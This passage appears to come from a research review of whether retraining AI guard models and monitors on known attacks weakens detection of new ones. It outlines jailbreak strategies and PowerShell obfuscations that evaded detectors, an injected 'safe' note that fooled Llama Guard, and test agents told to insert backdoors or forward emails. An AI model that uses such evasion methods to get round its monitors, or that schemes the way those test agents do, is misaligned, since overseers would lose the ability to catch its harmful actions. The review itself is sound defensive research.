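Fetterman tried to repair Foundation-Sec by prompting it to judge a script's overall purpose rather than its individual parts. With the new prompt, it caught all four `iwr` variants, but its misses on 43 of the variants with changed capitals rose from 5 to 12. It missed all four scripts with `invoke-expression` in lower case, up from one, and four scripts with altered capitals in `DownloadString` that it had caught before. Llama missed nothing under either prompt.

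Revising a prompt is a form of adaptation, so this is a small before-and-after test. The second prompt fixed one known failure but made detection of other rewrites worse. No weights changed, so feature distortion can't explain the new misses. Fetterman didn't match the two prompts' false-positive rates, so some of these misses may have occurred because the second prompt made the model less likely to flag anything.

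### How far this is erosion

Foundation-Sec caught 134 of the 153 rewritten scripts and Llama caught all of them, an apparent loss of 12.4 percentage points. Several reasons weigh against attributing this difference to adapting a monitor to known threats.

Nobody adapted Foundation-Sec to detect malicious scripts. Cisco states in its summary of the research that the training covered cybersecurity in general and did not specifically target PowerShell classification. Foundation-Sec and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct descend from the same pretrained model, but Cisco and Meta each added their own instruction training. Llama therefore isn't quite an earlier version of Foundation-Sec, and some of its robustness could come from Meta's training. The study is better evidence about specialising a model in a subject than about retraining a monitor on recent attacks.

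Sixteen of the 19 misses also came from just four techniques: using the `iwr` alias, assembling `Invoke-Expression` from a template, alternating its capitalization, and changing the capitalization of `IEX`. Fetterman tested four variants of each, and Foundation-Sec missed them all. Two more techniques account for the other three misses, and Foundation-Sec caught all 127 variants made with other techniques. Variants made with the same technique tend to succeed or fail together, so the results are closer to six observations of failure than to 19. Fetterman treats the results as priorities for further testing, not as estimates of how often attackers would succeed.

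A difference in threshold is harder to rule out. Foundation-Sec was more accurate on ordinary scripts because it raised fewer false alarms, not because it caught more malware. Llama's 95.3% accuracy on 148 scripts means it made seven errors. If all seven were false alarms, Llama wrongly flagged about 9.5% of harmless scripts and Foundation-Sec flagged none. The invented Monitor C had the same problem, because its detection of unknown threats fell along with its false-positive rate. Fetterman also measured the accuracies with the prompt about overall purpose but counted the 19 misses with a plainer prompt, so these rates may not apply to the main test.

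Llama's scores also lean further towards "malicious". Its average margin on malicious scripts was 8.15, compared with 3.75 for Foundation-Sec. This gap can make Foundation-Sec look more fragile even when rewriting a script affects both models equally. Suppose a script has these average margins and a rewrite lowers both by 5 points. Llama's falls to 3.15 and it still flags the script, while Foundation-Sec's falls to −1.25 and it doesn't. Raising Llama's threshold by 4.4 points would offset its higher average margin, and it would then miss the script too.

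A shifted threshold can't explain everything, though. Adding a constant to every score would not change whether blanking out a word raises or lowers the score, but for `Invoke-WebRequest` the direction differed between the models. Training changed how Foundation-Sec treats that command, which fits its failure on all four `iwr` variants. To find out how much of the remaining loss is real, researchers could raise Llama's threshold until it flags no more harmless scripts than Foundation-Sec, then count Llama's misses again.

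### Guards adapted to one example of each jailbreak

The rapid-response experiment by Peng and colleagues gave the opposite result, and it did adapt monitors to observed attacks. They took Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion weights, and used it to screen prompts for three different language models. They then adapted it to six jailbreak strategies and tested it on new prompts of the same form and on variants it had not seen:

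| Strategy | Form used in adaptation | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewords a request until it works | Also translates words, misspells sensitive ones and inserts random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Request hidden in a table or program to complete | Request hidden in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Model told to add a warning instead of refusing | Also told to begin by agreeing |
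| Many-shot | Prompt filled with examples of harmful answers | More examples |
| Crescendo | Conversation drifts gradually towards a forbidden topic | User's messages also encoded |
| Cipher | Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Morse code |

Fine-tuning the guard with one observed example of each attack strategy cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the known forms and more than 15-fold on unseen variants. Peng and colleagues reset the threshold to keep the original refusal rate, so a general increase in flagging is unlikely to explain the improvement. Adaptation therefore strengthened the guard against these unseen variants.

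The success rate counts an attack only if it gets past the guard and the protected model then gives a harmful answer. It differs from a detection rate because it leaves out attacks that the guard misses but the model refuses. The reductions are large enough that this difference probably doesn't change the direction of the result.

A single example is normally too little to train on, so Peng and colleagues asked another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to imitate the style of each observed jailbreak in prompts that pursued other harmful goals. They call this proliferation and made 1,000 attempts per strategy. After training on only repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, jailbreaks still succeeded 12% of the time on average across known forms and unseen variants. With all the generated prompts, that rate fell to about 1.3%. More varied training data also helped when Hendrycks and colleagues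 trained image classifiers on outliers.

Using a better model to write the prompts helped less reliably. The strongest model gave an attack success rate about 40% lower than the weakest, but the rate didn't fall steadily as the models got stronger. Some of the generated prompts also failed to make the intended request. One was supposed to ask for bomb-making instructions in the style of the Skeleton Key jailbreak, but asked how to build a community warning device from household items. A guard trained on many such prompts as examples of jailbreaks may learn to flag the framing even when the request is harmless.

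### Comparing the ways of adapting

All five methods that Peng and colleagues tested reduced the success of the unseen variants, but by different amounts. On the known forms, text patterns worked nearly as well as fine-tuning, but they did much worse than fine-tuning on the variants. Logistic regression on frozen embeddings also lost more of its advantage on the variants than the fine-tuned guard did.

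This result may not contradict the idea that frozen features generalise better, because the guard probably started with much better features for the task. The embeddings came from a small general-purpose model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, while the guard was far larger and already had safety training. Training a linear probe on the guard's own frozen activations would be a fairer comparison. Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned the guard with LoRA for only one pass through the data, so the experiment provides little evidence about heavier training.

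The bigger limitation is that every unseen variant belonged to a strategy the guard had trained on. To test the guard against a new strategy, researchers could adapt it to five of the six strategies and measure how well it detects the sixth before and after adaptation, repeating this for each strategy. They could run this test with the existing attacks and guards.

The test prompts were also a fixed set, so nobody searched for weaknesses in the adapted guard. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how a rapid-response system works may design attacks around it. Their own attack on the original guard shows how this might happen. Many-shot prompts never got past the guard at first, so the researchers added a note to each message saying that it was safe and that its safety assessment should be "safe". The note fooled the guard, which is a language model that follows instructions.

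### What researchers have tested since

Later studies have adapted guards to more attacks, but most have not tested whether the guards detect a withheld technique. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) updated a guard built on GPT-2, a small, old language model, on ten kinds of jailbreak. For each kind, they used about 50 prompts for the update and another 50 for testing. They also measured F1 on 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of them harmful, to check whether the updates reduced the guard's existing performance.

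With LoRA, the updated guard caught at least 90% of held-out prompts for every jailbreak, and its median F1 on ordinary prompts was 85. That score moved by no more than 0.4 points during the updates, so the guard showed little sign of forgetting. With full fine-tuning, the guard caught every held-out jailbreak, but its F1 was only 80.

A guard that flags everything would do about as well as the fully fine-tuned one. It would catch every jailbreak. On the ordinary prompts, it would catch all 640 harmful cases and 67% of its flags would be right, for an F1 of 80.3. The fully fine-tuned guard scored between 80.0 and 80.1 after all ten updates. If Yang, Fu and colleagues calculated F1 with harmful prompts as the cases to catch, as is usual, full fine-tuning may have taught the guard to flag almost anything. The updates contained only jailbreaks, so they gave the guard no examples of prompts it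 shouldn't flag. Reporting the share of the 314 harmless prompts that each version flagged would show whether this happened.

A further experiment updated one guard on all ten jailbreaks in turn and, after each update, tested it on the jailbreak it had just learned. The guard caught every held-out prompt. Also testing it each time on the jailbreaks it had not yet learned would have directly measured whether the updates weakened it against unknown ones, with almost no extra work.

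*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested a continuously retrained detector on attacks it hadn't seen. The attacks were 56 adversarial suffixes, made by two automated methods and attached to 50 harmful requests. A separate monitor, which tries to isolate the adversarial part of a prompt, detected four times as many of these attacks as the retrained detector did. This is good evidence that retraining on recent traffic did not prepare the detector for a different kind of attack. But the two monitors differ in design, and the retrained detector may have missed the same attacks before its updates.

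*DARWIN* (2026) generates new attacks because past ones cover a narrow range. An attacking system keeps developing jailbreaks, and a guard keeps training on them. The resulting guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe cases across nine benchmarks, more than any other guard in the comparison. The other guards had different training data and starting models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the continued training. Ming and colleagues have followed a guard through six updates in production.

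### Training on one kind of misbehaviour

Tests on a model's own misbehaviour come closer to withholding a whole kind of threat. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,010 test cases in three categories: safety violations, which include harmful answers and insecure code; sycophancy and bias, where answers follow a misleading hint; and specification gaming, where the model exploits a loophole in how a task is scored, for example by fabricating citations to satisfy an evaluator.

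Each example of misbehaviour has a harmless counterpart that responds to the same request. A monitor therefore can't do well by recognising the topic or source of the prompt, as it could on the public jailbreak datasets that Fomin studied. For sycophancy, the researchers kept only cases in which a model answered correctly without a hint but switched to a wrong answer when a hint suggested it. For specification gaming, two experts had to agree that the model was exploiting a loophole, not just making a mistake.

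They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct with LoRA, on all the categories together and on individual ones, to test whether training on known, easily produced misbehaviour helps a monitor detect unseen and subtler kinds. Detection improved mostly for misbehaviour similar to the training examples, and the gains did not reliably carry over to strategies the monitor hadn't seen.

The researchers trained an existing model on one kind of misbehaviour and tested it on others, so this design could show whether training weakened detection of the other kinds. But a lack of improvement on those kinds doesn't show that detection got worse. Misses would also have to be compared at the same false-positive rate before and after training, because for most of the 22 language models the researchers tested as monitors, fewer misses came with more false alarms.

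The training data may be part of why the improvement was narrow. The test paired misbehaviour with a harmless response to the same request, but the 153,581 training examples did not have to be paired this way. A model could therefore reduce its training error by learning which topics or formats tended to go with misbehaviour, and those cues would help little on a different category.

### Tuning prompts to detect scheming

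*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) adapted monitors by changing only the prompt. The monitors look for scheming, in which an AI agent pursues a goal that people did not give it while deceiving them about its actions. Each monitor reads the agent's messages and tool use, but not its private reasoning, and gives the record a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

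Real examples of scheming are rare, so the researchers had language models write 2,000 records of agents at work, half of them scheming, and used these to choose prompts. They then tested the monitors on 7,500 records of agents running in real software environments. In the harmful half of the test records, the agent had secret instructions, for example to insert a backdoor or forward private emails. Automatic checks confirmed that the agent had succeeded, so the labels did not depend on another model's judgement.

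The three monitors all used Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had different prompts. One had a minimal prompt, one had the best prompt from a simple search, and one had a prompt produced by GEPA, an automated method that optimises prompts much more heavily. The scores covered only false-positive rates below 20%, so a monitor could not improve its score just by flagging more. Companies run monitors at much lower false-positive rates than that.

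Prompts chosen on the artificial records also worked in the realistic environments. Heavier optimisation did no better there than the simple search, and pushing it further led to overfitting, meaning that improvement on the artificial records stopped carrying over. This doesn't mean that the monitor became worse than it was with the minimal prompt. Kang and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers, where moderate adversarial training helped against unseen attacks and stronger training lost part of that gain.

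The shift in this test was also fairly small. The environments and secret tasks were new, but they fit the definition of scheming that the researchers used to generate the artificial records. Storf and colleagues also left out failed sabotage attempts, which made up about 49% of the records in which an agent had a secret task. A monitor might perform differently on clumsy or abandoned attempts.

### Guard models that collapsed after harmless training

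A guard can lose much of its ability without training on any threat. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. This was meant to imitate a company that adapts a guard to its own field using only harmless data. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for words that signal refusal:

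| Guard model | Refused, before | Refused, after | Neither refused nor complied, before | Neither refused nor complied, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 65% | 90% |
| LlamaGuard | 5% | 15% | 90% | 75% |

Granite Guardian's refusals disappeared completely after training. Its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, which had been well apart, became almost identical. Hossain and colleagues suggest that guard models are fragile because their representation of harm is concentrated in a few activation directions, which further training can easily overwrite.

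The table is a poor measure of detection, however. Guard models usually reply with a label such as "unsafe", which a search for refusals may not count. LlamaGuard refused only 5% of harmful prompts before further training, although it is a working safety classifier. After training, none of Granite Guardian's outputs fitted either category, so the training may have broken its ability to answer at all, and not only its ability to recognize harm. The test also used 20 prompts, so each one changes the result by 5 percentage points.

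A second test gives firmer evidence about WildGuard. It used prompts from four public benchmarks, and LlamaGuard judged the results. After the Alpaca training, the success rate of attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. It rose on all four benchmarks, most on AdvBench, where it went from 14% to 27%.

This before-and-after comparison tests the guards' fragility, not the effect of adapting them to threats. The training data contained no attacks and did not train the guards to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The test prompts asked for things like malware and drug recipes, which safety classifiers commonly cover. The guards therefore seem to have become worse at detecting known threats, rather than better at detecting known threats at the expense of unknown ones. A developer who retrains a guard on new jailbreaks would normally include labelled examples of both harmful and harmless prompts,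 as Peng and colleagues did, so the guard would still be trained to tell them apart.

The result still matters to developers who fine-tune a guard for some other purpose, such as teaching it the vocabulary of a hospital. Hossain and colleagues reduced the damage with a penalty on changes to the activations that separate harmful from harmless prompts:

P = E ‖w ⊙ U(h_new(x) − h_old(x))‖²

Here h_old(x) and h_new(x) are a layer's activations for a prompt x before and during training. U picks out the 32 directions that best separate harmful from harmless prompts, and w makes changes count more in directions where the activations are larger. The method sums the penalty over several layers and averages it over a small set of both kinds of prompt. The penalty lets the network change freely as long as the activations along those directions aren't affected, whereas L2-SP restrains every weight.

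With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts after training, and the success rate of attacks on WildGuard fell to 3.6%, below its original level. But the set used to calculate the penalty contained only 38 different harmful prompts. In the physical harm category, no attacks on WildGuard succeeded before the Alpaca training or after training without the penalty, but 10% succeeded after training with it, which may represent a single prompt. Hossain and colleagues attribute the increase to the set having too few examples of physical harm.

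## Deployed guard models updated as new threats appear

Careless training can damage a guard, as Hossain and colleagues found, but a guard left unchanged also misses more jailbreaks as attackers invent new ones. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on one month of labelled prompts and tested it on prompts from the following nine months of 2023. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A developer who doesn't adapt a guard accepts this kind of loss, which, like the decay of malware detectors, is not erosion.

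### A fixed detector and a retrained one

The researchers also retrained the detector every week on all the data so far, either with correct labels or with labels from the previous week's detector. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught:

| Detector | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.1% false positives, last month only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month, then fixed | 98.0% | 95.8% | 94.5% |
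| Retrained weekly with correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% | – |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

At the stricter rate, retraining cut misses from 4.2% to 0.3%, and it needed no human labels after the first month.

Most of these jailbreaks were probably known threats by the time the retrained detector encountered them. The researchers built 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks from 76 templates posted on one website. They paired the templates with different harmful requests and used visitors' votes to simulate how each template spread. Once a template had appeared, the detector could learn it, and the same template could keep appearing in its inputs for months. The results are good evidence that retraining keeps a detector up to date with attacks in circulation, but they don't separately measure how well it detects attacks it has never seen.

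Retraining can also make a detector worse if the labels are poor. A detector that labels its own data can learn its early mistakes as if they were correct. When the detector started from one week of labelled data instead of a month, weekly retraining on its own labels lowered the catch rate from 98.0% to 97.5% at 1% false positives, although it still helped at 0.3%. A classifier trained on Llama's frozen features fell from 96.4% to 95.6% with its own labels but rose to 99.9% with correct ones. Both losses are under one percentage point and come from single runs, so they may be chance.

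Freezing the features did not protect against drift here. Without retraining, the frozen version caught 96.4% of later jailbreaks, while the fully fine-tuned version caught 98.0%.

### Testing a suspected jailbreak on other requests

Weekly retraining works when jailbreaks change slowly. *JailbreaksOverTime* proposes a second monitor, active monitoring, for attacks unlike any in the training data. It judges a prompt by its effect rather than its wording.

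Active monitoring starts only when a moderation classifier flags the model's reply as harmful. A language model then separates the harmful request from the text around it and replaces the request with ten others, each asking for a different kind of harm. If a small model's replies to the ten new prompts contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the surrounding text as a jailbreak. It requires several kinds because some prompts work for only one request. With those prompts, the small model tends to ignore the substitute and answer the original request, so all ten replies contain the same kind of harm.

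At a 1% false-positive rate, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful reply, fewer than the retrained detector did. But it caught more of the successful automated attacks that were unseen. It caught 51% of those built with AutoDAN and 79% of those built with GCG, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%.

Active monitoring has no trained weights of its own, so retraining the main detector can't weaken it. But it detects an attack only after the attack has worked, so it is better suited to finding new jailbreaks for the next round of training than to blocking them.

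### How Sangfor updates its guard

Ming and colleagues provide the most detailed record of a guard that a company kept updating while customers used it. Sangfor deployed the first version, v0, with 1.7 billion weights, on 30 March 2026. Over the next three months, the company found 15 threats that the guard handled badly. Ming and colleagues follow six of them through six updates.

Three of the six were new disguises for familiar harms: requests in classical Chinese, requests framed as role-play, and requests written as systems of equations. The other three were new kinds of harm: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling.

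An update begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm a threat and supply a description with at least 30 examples. Language models use these to write about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmless. If the threat is a new way to disguise harmful requests, the models work out rewriting rules from the examples and apply them to plain requests covering ten categories of harm. If the threat is a new kind of harm, the models write harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic, so the guard can't do well by recognising the topic alone.

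The deployed guard then classifies each new prompt eight times. Sangfor keeps every prompt that the guard gets wrong at least once or is uncertain about, but only some of the easy ones. Most of the difficult prompts belong to the type, harmful or harmless, that the guard handles less well, so Sangfor balances them by keeping more easy prompts of the other type. Between 50% and 70% of the batch remains.

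This balance affects the false-positive rate. In a test on gambling, reversing the proportions of easy prompts raised the share of harmless prompts flagged from 1.5% to 8.0%, while detection fell from 98.9% to 96.6%.

For each update, Sangfor trains all the weights of the base model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the data retained from every round so far, rather than fine-tuning the guard in service. (One formula in the paper has training start from the current guard, but both descriptions of the training procedure start from the base model.) Any distortion of the features in one round is therefore not carried into the next, whereas the effects of repeated LoRA updates can build up, as Shuttleworth and colleagues found. Sangfor can also discard a bad round without it affecting later guards.

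Sangfor trained the first version on about 200,000 examples and presumably keeps them all, in which case each round adds little more than 1% to the training data. The record therefore shows the effect of adding examples of a new threat to a large training set and retraining from scratch, not of fine-tuning a finished guard on the new threat alone.

Sangfor's system deploys a new version of its guard model if the version's F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If F1 on the new threat is below 90, the system generates more data. If it is between 90 and 95, the guard gets an extra stage of reinforcement learning. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. The system dealt with 14 of the 15 threats and failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data.

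### Threats the guard had not yet met

Ming and colleagues tested every version on all six threats, including those its training data didn't yet cover. The results therefore show how the guard's performance on an unknown threat changed over several updates aimed at other threats. The table gives F1 scores, with asterisks marking scores on threats the guard had already trained on. It leaves out classical Chinese, which every updated version had trained on.

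| Version and threat added | Territorial claims | Dangerous advice | Gambling | Role-play | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 21.56 | 60.96 | 52.42 | 84.13 | 57.95 |
| v1, classical Chinese | 24.62 | 71.29 | 58.05 | 86.82 | 57.40 |
| v2, territorial claims | 98.98* | 70.00 | 55.46 | 84.77 | 62.85 |
| v3, dangerous advice | 98.85* | 99.21* | 59.97 | 87.05 | 64.69 |
| v4, gambling | 99.36* | 99.61* | 98.61* | 87.33 | 66.61 |
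| v5, role-play | 98.99* | 99.21* | 99.03* | 98.44* | 68.67 |
| v6, equations | 99.12* | 99.22* | 98.20* | 97.87* | 97.00* |

The scores without asterisks mostly rise from one version to the next, whereas they should fall if training on known threats weakened the guard against unknown ones. Of the 15 changes, 11 are increases and four are decreases, and the largest decrease is 2.59 points, for gambling at v2. The guard scored higher on all five threats just before each threat's own training round than it had at v0.

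Three of the four decreases came at v2, and the territorial data may not have caused them. Sangfor had put v1 through the reinforcement-learning stage but not v2. Before that stage, v1 scored 69.35 on dangerous advice, slightly below v2's 70.00. For dangerous advice, at least, the decrease seems to come from skipping that stage.

The improvements on threats the guard had not yet been trained on were small compared with the gains from direct training. Its score on equations rose by 10.7 points over five rounds aimed at other threats, then by 28.3 points in the round aimed at equations. The guard had a wide generalisation gap on most of these threats, and Sangfor still had to find each one and train the guard on it.

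### An extra training stage that helped only on known threats

One result in the record does look like erosion. After ordinary training, v5 scored below 95 on role-play, so it went through the reinforcement-learning stage. In this stage, the guard judges prompts from all the accumulated data and receives a reward for correct verdicts. Misses cost it more than false alarms do, and the prompts it still gets wrong count most. Ming and colleagues report F1 for the same model before and after:

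| Threat | Before the extra stage | After the extra stage |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 93.76 | 96.41 |
| Territorial claims | 97.62 | 98.99 |
| Dangerous advice | 97.59 | 99.21 |
| Gambling | 97.03 | 99.03 |
| Role-play | 93.46 | 98.44 |
| Equations (not yet met) | 73.19 | 68.67 |

The guard improved on all five known threats but got 4.5 points worse on the one it had not seen. Unlike the comparisons between versions, this comparison follows a single model through further training, which is closer to how most developers adapt a guard.

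The pattern may not hold generally. At v1, the same kind of stage raised the score on dangerous advice, a threat the guard had not yet encountered, by about 2 points. The final v5 also scored 2 points higher on equations than v4, so the update as a whole didn't lower the score. Since the stage penalizes misses more than false alarms, it may have made the guard flag more harmless equations, which could have lowered F1 even if the guard caught just as many attacks.

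### What the F1 scores can hide

A guard's F1 on a threat it hasn't seen before can rise even if it doesn't catch more of that threat at the same false-positive rate. For example, the equations test set has 413 harmful prompts and 497 harmless ones, so a guard that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 62.4, higher than either v0 or v1.

The rise in F1 from 57.95 to 68.67 could be entirely due to the guard flagging more prompts. Suppose a guard catches 48% of attacks and flags 15% of harmless prompts, for an F1 of about 58. If its developer changes only the threshold, lowering it, the guard might catch 80% of attacks and flag 44% of harmless prompts, for an F1 of about 69, without getting any better at distinguishing attacks from harmless prompts.

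On role-play, a higher F1 could instead hide a drop in detection. The first version caught 97.4% of these attacks but also flagged 66.9% of harmless role-play. Even if it had caught every attack, the same number of false alarms would have limited its F1 to 85.4. V4 scored 87.33, so false alarms must have fallen. Detection may have fallen too, since a guard that caught 90% of attacks and flagged about 32% of harmless prompts would score roughly the same.

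Two other test sets avoid this confusion, because they contain only harmful prompts. With no harmless prompts to flag, every flag is correct, and the detection rate D follows from F1 (written as a fraction):

D = F1 / (2 − F1)

Ming and colleagues built one set with LogicBreak, a published attack that rewrites requests in formal logic. They took the other from DeepInception, a published role-play attack. Before the guard had trained on either kind of disguise, it caught these shares:

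| Attack | v0 | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicBreak | 55.6% | 64.2% | 54.8% | 59.6% | 59.0% | 63.0% |
| DeepInception | 69.8% | 74.7% | 76.6% | 85.3% | 79.6% | trained on role-play |

Detection of both attacks rose overall, but less smoothly than you would expect from the F1 table. LogicBreak detection fell by 9.4 points at v2, again the version that followed a reinforcement-learning stage. These rates alone don't show that the guard got better at telling attacks from safe inputs, since a guard that simply flagged more would also catch more of both attacks.

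A large general increase in flagging is unlikely, though. Between v0 and v5, the guard's F1 rose on some of six general safety benchmarks and fell by less than 0.3 points on the others. One of the six, XSTest, includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, and the guard's score on it rose by 3.7 points.

Chance is harder to rule out because Sangfor trained each version only once. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which no update targeted, F1 fell from 77.75 to 73.76 between v3 and v4, then rose to 76.95 at v5. Both changes were larger than any of the four decreases on unseen threats and most of the increases. The 15 changes also come from only five updates, each of which affects several threats, so they are not independent evidence.

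Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, which sells the guard. The team repeated the updates with three other base models but reports only the first and last versions, so readers cannot see how each update in those runs affected detection of threats the guard had not yet been updated for. Sangfor has released the test sets. If it also published each version's detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, readers could check directly whether the updates weakened detection of those threats.

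The choice of test prompts probably doesn't explain the upward trend. Ming and colleagues describe the harmful prompts as cases that got past the deployed guard. If staff had picked prompts because they beat the latest version, it should score lower than earlier versions. The selection also can't have been strict, since v4's F1 of 87.33 means it caught at least 77% of the role-play attacks.

### Guards that learn only what they notice

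AdaptiveGuard, by Yang and colleagues, triggers its own updates. It uses its internal features to measure each prompt's Mahalanobis distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in its training data. This distance accounts for how much prompts normally vary in each direction. If a prompt is farther from both averages than 99% of training prompts, the guard flags it as new and updates itself with LoRA.

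In Yang and colleagues' test, this novelty detector flagged about 95% of jailbreak prompts as new and wrongly flagged about 3% of ordinary ones. The jailbreaks were easy to detect because they included requests in Base64, in Zulu and inside computer programs. A new kind of harm written in plain language may not look unusual.

Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six threats. Its novelty detector flagged no prompts for two of them, territorial claims and dangerous advice, so the guard was not trained on them and had F1 scores of 18.80 and 70.05, respectively. For the other four threats, the detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the prompts as new. They trained the guard on the full batches for those threats anyway, and its F1 scores reached between 86 and 95.

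The two threats that AdaptiveGuard did not learn may also provide a small before-and-after test. Ming and colleagues describe AdaptiveGuard as fine-tuning the deployed guard, which suggests that they started from Sangfor's v0. If so, LoRA updates on the other threats lowered the score on territorial claims by 2.8 points and raised the score on dangerous advice by 9.1, a result as mixed as those from full retraining.

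Sangfor looks for new kinds of harm by meaning. An embedding model turns each conversation x into a list of numbers φ(x), and the system calculates its average distance from the ten most similar training examples x′:

s(x) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

For instance, if the average cosine similarity to those ten examples is 0.6, the score is 0.4. The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples, groups similar ones together and sends any group of at least 30 to a person, who decides whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise. After each update the system recalculates the scores, so a harm the guard has learned no longer counts as new. An attacker who sends only a few prompts would not form a large enough group. Ming and colleagues give no detection rate for the method.

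*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for novelty in a sequence of attack prompts instead of in single ones. For each known attack method, the system calculates the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new prompt. A small share p is evidence that the prompt came from some other method, and −log p measures how strong that evidence is.

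For each known method, the system averages this evidence over the last ten prompts. It then takes the lowest average and raises an alarm after three high results in a row. If p is typically 0.5 for one known method and 0.01 for another, the averages are about 0.7 and 4.6. The lowest is 0.7, so the system raises no alarm, because one known method explains the prompts well. If the typical values are 0.02 and 0.01, the lowest average is about 3.9, which is high because neither method explains the prompts well.

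This version detected 45.8% of unseen attack methods, and another version that uses the whole history detected 64.8%. When Qian and colleagues added either version to an existing guard, the share of originally successful jailbreaks that were escalated rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The guard doesn't change, so it keeps whatever ability it has against unknown threats. But the method assumes a sequence made up of attacks, while most prompts to a real service are harmless.

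### Adapting through stored rules

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) adapts a guard without training it. The system, developed mainly at Google, is for AI agents that handle private data, where the right decision often depends on an organisation's own rules. When users report mistakes, a language model turns the reports into general written rules. If similar cases have opposite answers, the system also writes narrow rules for each answer. For each new case, it adds the most relevant rules to the guard's prompt.

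A general rule takes effect only after enough evidence has accumulated. With s cases supporting a rule and c contradicting it, the system uses a cautious estimate of the rule's reliability, the 5% point of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. With no contradictions, this equals

0.05^(1/(s + 1))

A rule scores 0.22 with one supporting case, 0.549 with four and 0.61 with five. The threshold is 0.55, so a rule needs five supporting cases before it reaches the guard.

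In simulated deployments of five to ten days, adaptation raised F1 from 0.818 to 0.962. When Kim and colleagues randomly reversed 20% of the reported labels, F1 still reached 0.917, compared with 0.854 if rules took effect without the evidence test. Random errors are a fairly mild challenge, though, and five consistent false reports might be enough to create a rule that lets an attack through.

If no stored rule applies to a case, the guard makes the same decision as before, so it can't get worse at such cases. The risk comes from new threats that resemble an old case. A rule that allows employees to share routine information might cause the guard to let through a new kind of data theft that it would otherwise have stopped. Kim and colleagues tested on new scenarios from the same three benchmarks that supplied the reports, so their results don't show how often this happens.

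### What each design protects

These systems take different precautions against the losses that an update can cause:

| System | Threats already learned | General screening | Threats not yet met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sangfor's guard | Retrains on all retained data and checks every earlier threat | Keeps general data in training | No check before release |
| AdaptiveGuard | Adds LoRA updates without replaying old attacks | Leaves the original weights fixed | Learns them only if they look unusual |
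| LiSA | Keeps past reports and rebuilds its rules from them | Leaves the guard unchanged | Uses the original decision if no rule applies |
| *JailbreaksOverTime* | Retrains on all earlier prompts | Includes ordinary prompts in each update | Runs a separate monitor based on harmful replies |

Sangfor's precautions for known threats worked well. No threat's score later fell more than 1.4 points below its level just after the round that addressed it. But the release rule allows larger declines. It compares each version only with the previous one, so a threat's score could fall 4 points in each of five rounds and every version would still pass.

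The rule also can't detect erosion, since it covers only threats the guard has trained on. The reinforcement-learning stage at v5 passed it easily while the score on equations was falling. Sangfor could test for erosion by training a second copy of each new version with one earlier threat left out of the data, then comparing how well successive copies detect that threat. Ordinary training takes about six hours on eight GPUs, and customers would keep the fully trained guard in the meantime.
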